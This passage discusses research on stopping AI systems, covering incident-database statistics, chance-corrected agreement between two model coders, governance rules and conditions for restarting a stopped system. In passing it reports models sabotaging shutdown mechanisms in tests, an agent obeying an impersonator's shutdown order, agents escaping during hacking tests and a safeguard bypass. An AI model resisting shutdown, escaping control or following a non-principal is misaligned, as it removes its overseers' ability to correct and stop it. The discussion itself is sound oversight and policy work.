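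A *sequenced* stop is typical of a process plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so trained people must shut the equipment down in a safe order. A *networked* stop is typical of a railway, where halting one train affects others, so somebody must coordinate the stop across the system.

AI agents need a distributed stop because one company may run the model, another the cloud servers and a third the accounts that the agent uses, and each can halt only part of the activity. The agent may also resist being stopped. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate was about 16 percent in a more realistic test, and neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use. An agent can also obey a stop order from the wrong person. One shut itself down and deleted its files for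 a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop control therefore has to check who is giving the order.

### How often somebody stopped the system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,480 reported incidents of harm or near misses involving AI. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

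| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 (80%) |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common kind of stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one. In the other 632, the study classified a stop as possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. Technology was more often missing for vehicles, robots and agents.

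The 80 percent figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete. The study doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child. But it does count Uber's suspension of testing after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, although that harm was also complete. The similarity between the two decisions suggests that the rule is hard to apply consistently.

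The study also defines "possible" broadly. The category includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that only technology that did not yet exist could have prevented. The study classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop, probably because its definition is so broad.

### What two language models can establish

Using two models exposes judgements on which they differ. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, they gave the same answer in 80 percent of incidents about what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent about whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement is luck. If most incidents have no stop, two coders who often answer "none" will frequently match by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

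kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what had stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement:

(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

Kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.32 for the feasibility question. The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends on this less reliable question. However, technology would become the more common gap only if more than 190 of the 506 "legal" cases, or 38 percent, moved to the technical group, so the direction of the result may be right even if many cases were misclassified.

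The two models can agree on a wrong answer, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification in five. He did not choose the 24 at random, so they give only a rough idea of the error rate. He fixed the questions before the models classified the 1,400 incidents, which limited his freedom to fit the questions to his theory. But he registered the rules for resolving disagreements only after both models had finished and he had reviewed a preview of 200 incidents. Resolving the contested cases the other way would have raised the share without a stop to about 86 percent.

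The database collects reported harms and near misses, so it tends to miss cases where an engineer quietly halts a system before anything happens. Better coding of the reports could not remove this bias. The study therefore shows that public accounts of AI harm seldom include a stop, but it cannot show how often attempts to stop a dangerous system fail.

### Who may order a stop

Perez also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

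South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of certain digital services, but only at the request of a government agency. The AI Act's stop button is for an overseer inside the organisation that uses the system. A country could sensibly have both powers. An agency can notice a pattern across several companies and does not lose revenue when a service stops, but it will rarely know about a fault within minutes. An overseer may see the fault first, but may work for a manager who wants the system to keep running.

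Perez criticises the AI Act for not specifying who may order a suspension or on what evidence. This seems fair for the overseer's stop button but less so for the Act as a whole, since national authorities can require companies to correct or withdraw dangerous systems. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems in operation. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The EU's trading rules are more specific than any of these, because they combine a kill function with automatic limits.

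### When may a stopped system restart?

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a risky system but does not specify when the deployer may use it again. Somebody loses money or a service every hour the system is stopped, and pressure to restart can build before anyone understands the fault. OpenAI's agents escaped again the day after the company resumed its hacking tests.

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 shows how a restart can work when no rule governs it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had demonstrated a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known. After it trained a classifier to block the bypass,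 access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The evidence for restarting addressed the reason for stopping. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely leave out this kind of staged reopening. But the government never published its order, so outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had to prove. Blocking one known method also does not show that other methods will fail. American regulators set clearer conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service.

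A restart rule for the retailer's screening program could first require keeping the faulty version and its logs, so that repairs don't destroy the evidence. The provider would then explain the cause and test the corrected program on applications from qualified people with career breaks. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 such applications without a wrongful rejection would put the error rate for this group below about 1 percent. Someone who does not depend on the recruitment team's targets would approve the restart. For the first few weeks, the program would only make recommendations, and recruiters would read every application.

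The rule should also cover the 120 people the program wrongly rejected. If the retailer is not allowed to restart the program until it has reassessed them, it has a reason to do so quickly. But a manager who knows that stopping will lead to months of repair work may hesitate to stop on an uncertain warning. A short precautionary pause should therefore be easy to end if an investigation finds no fault, and the heavier conditions should apply only once it finds one.
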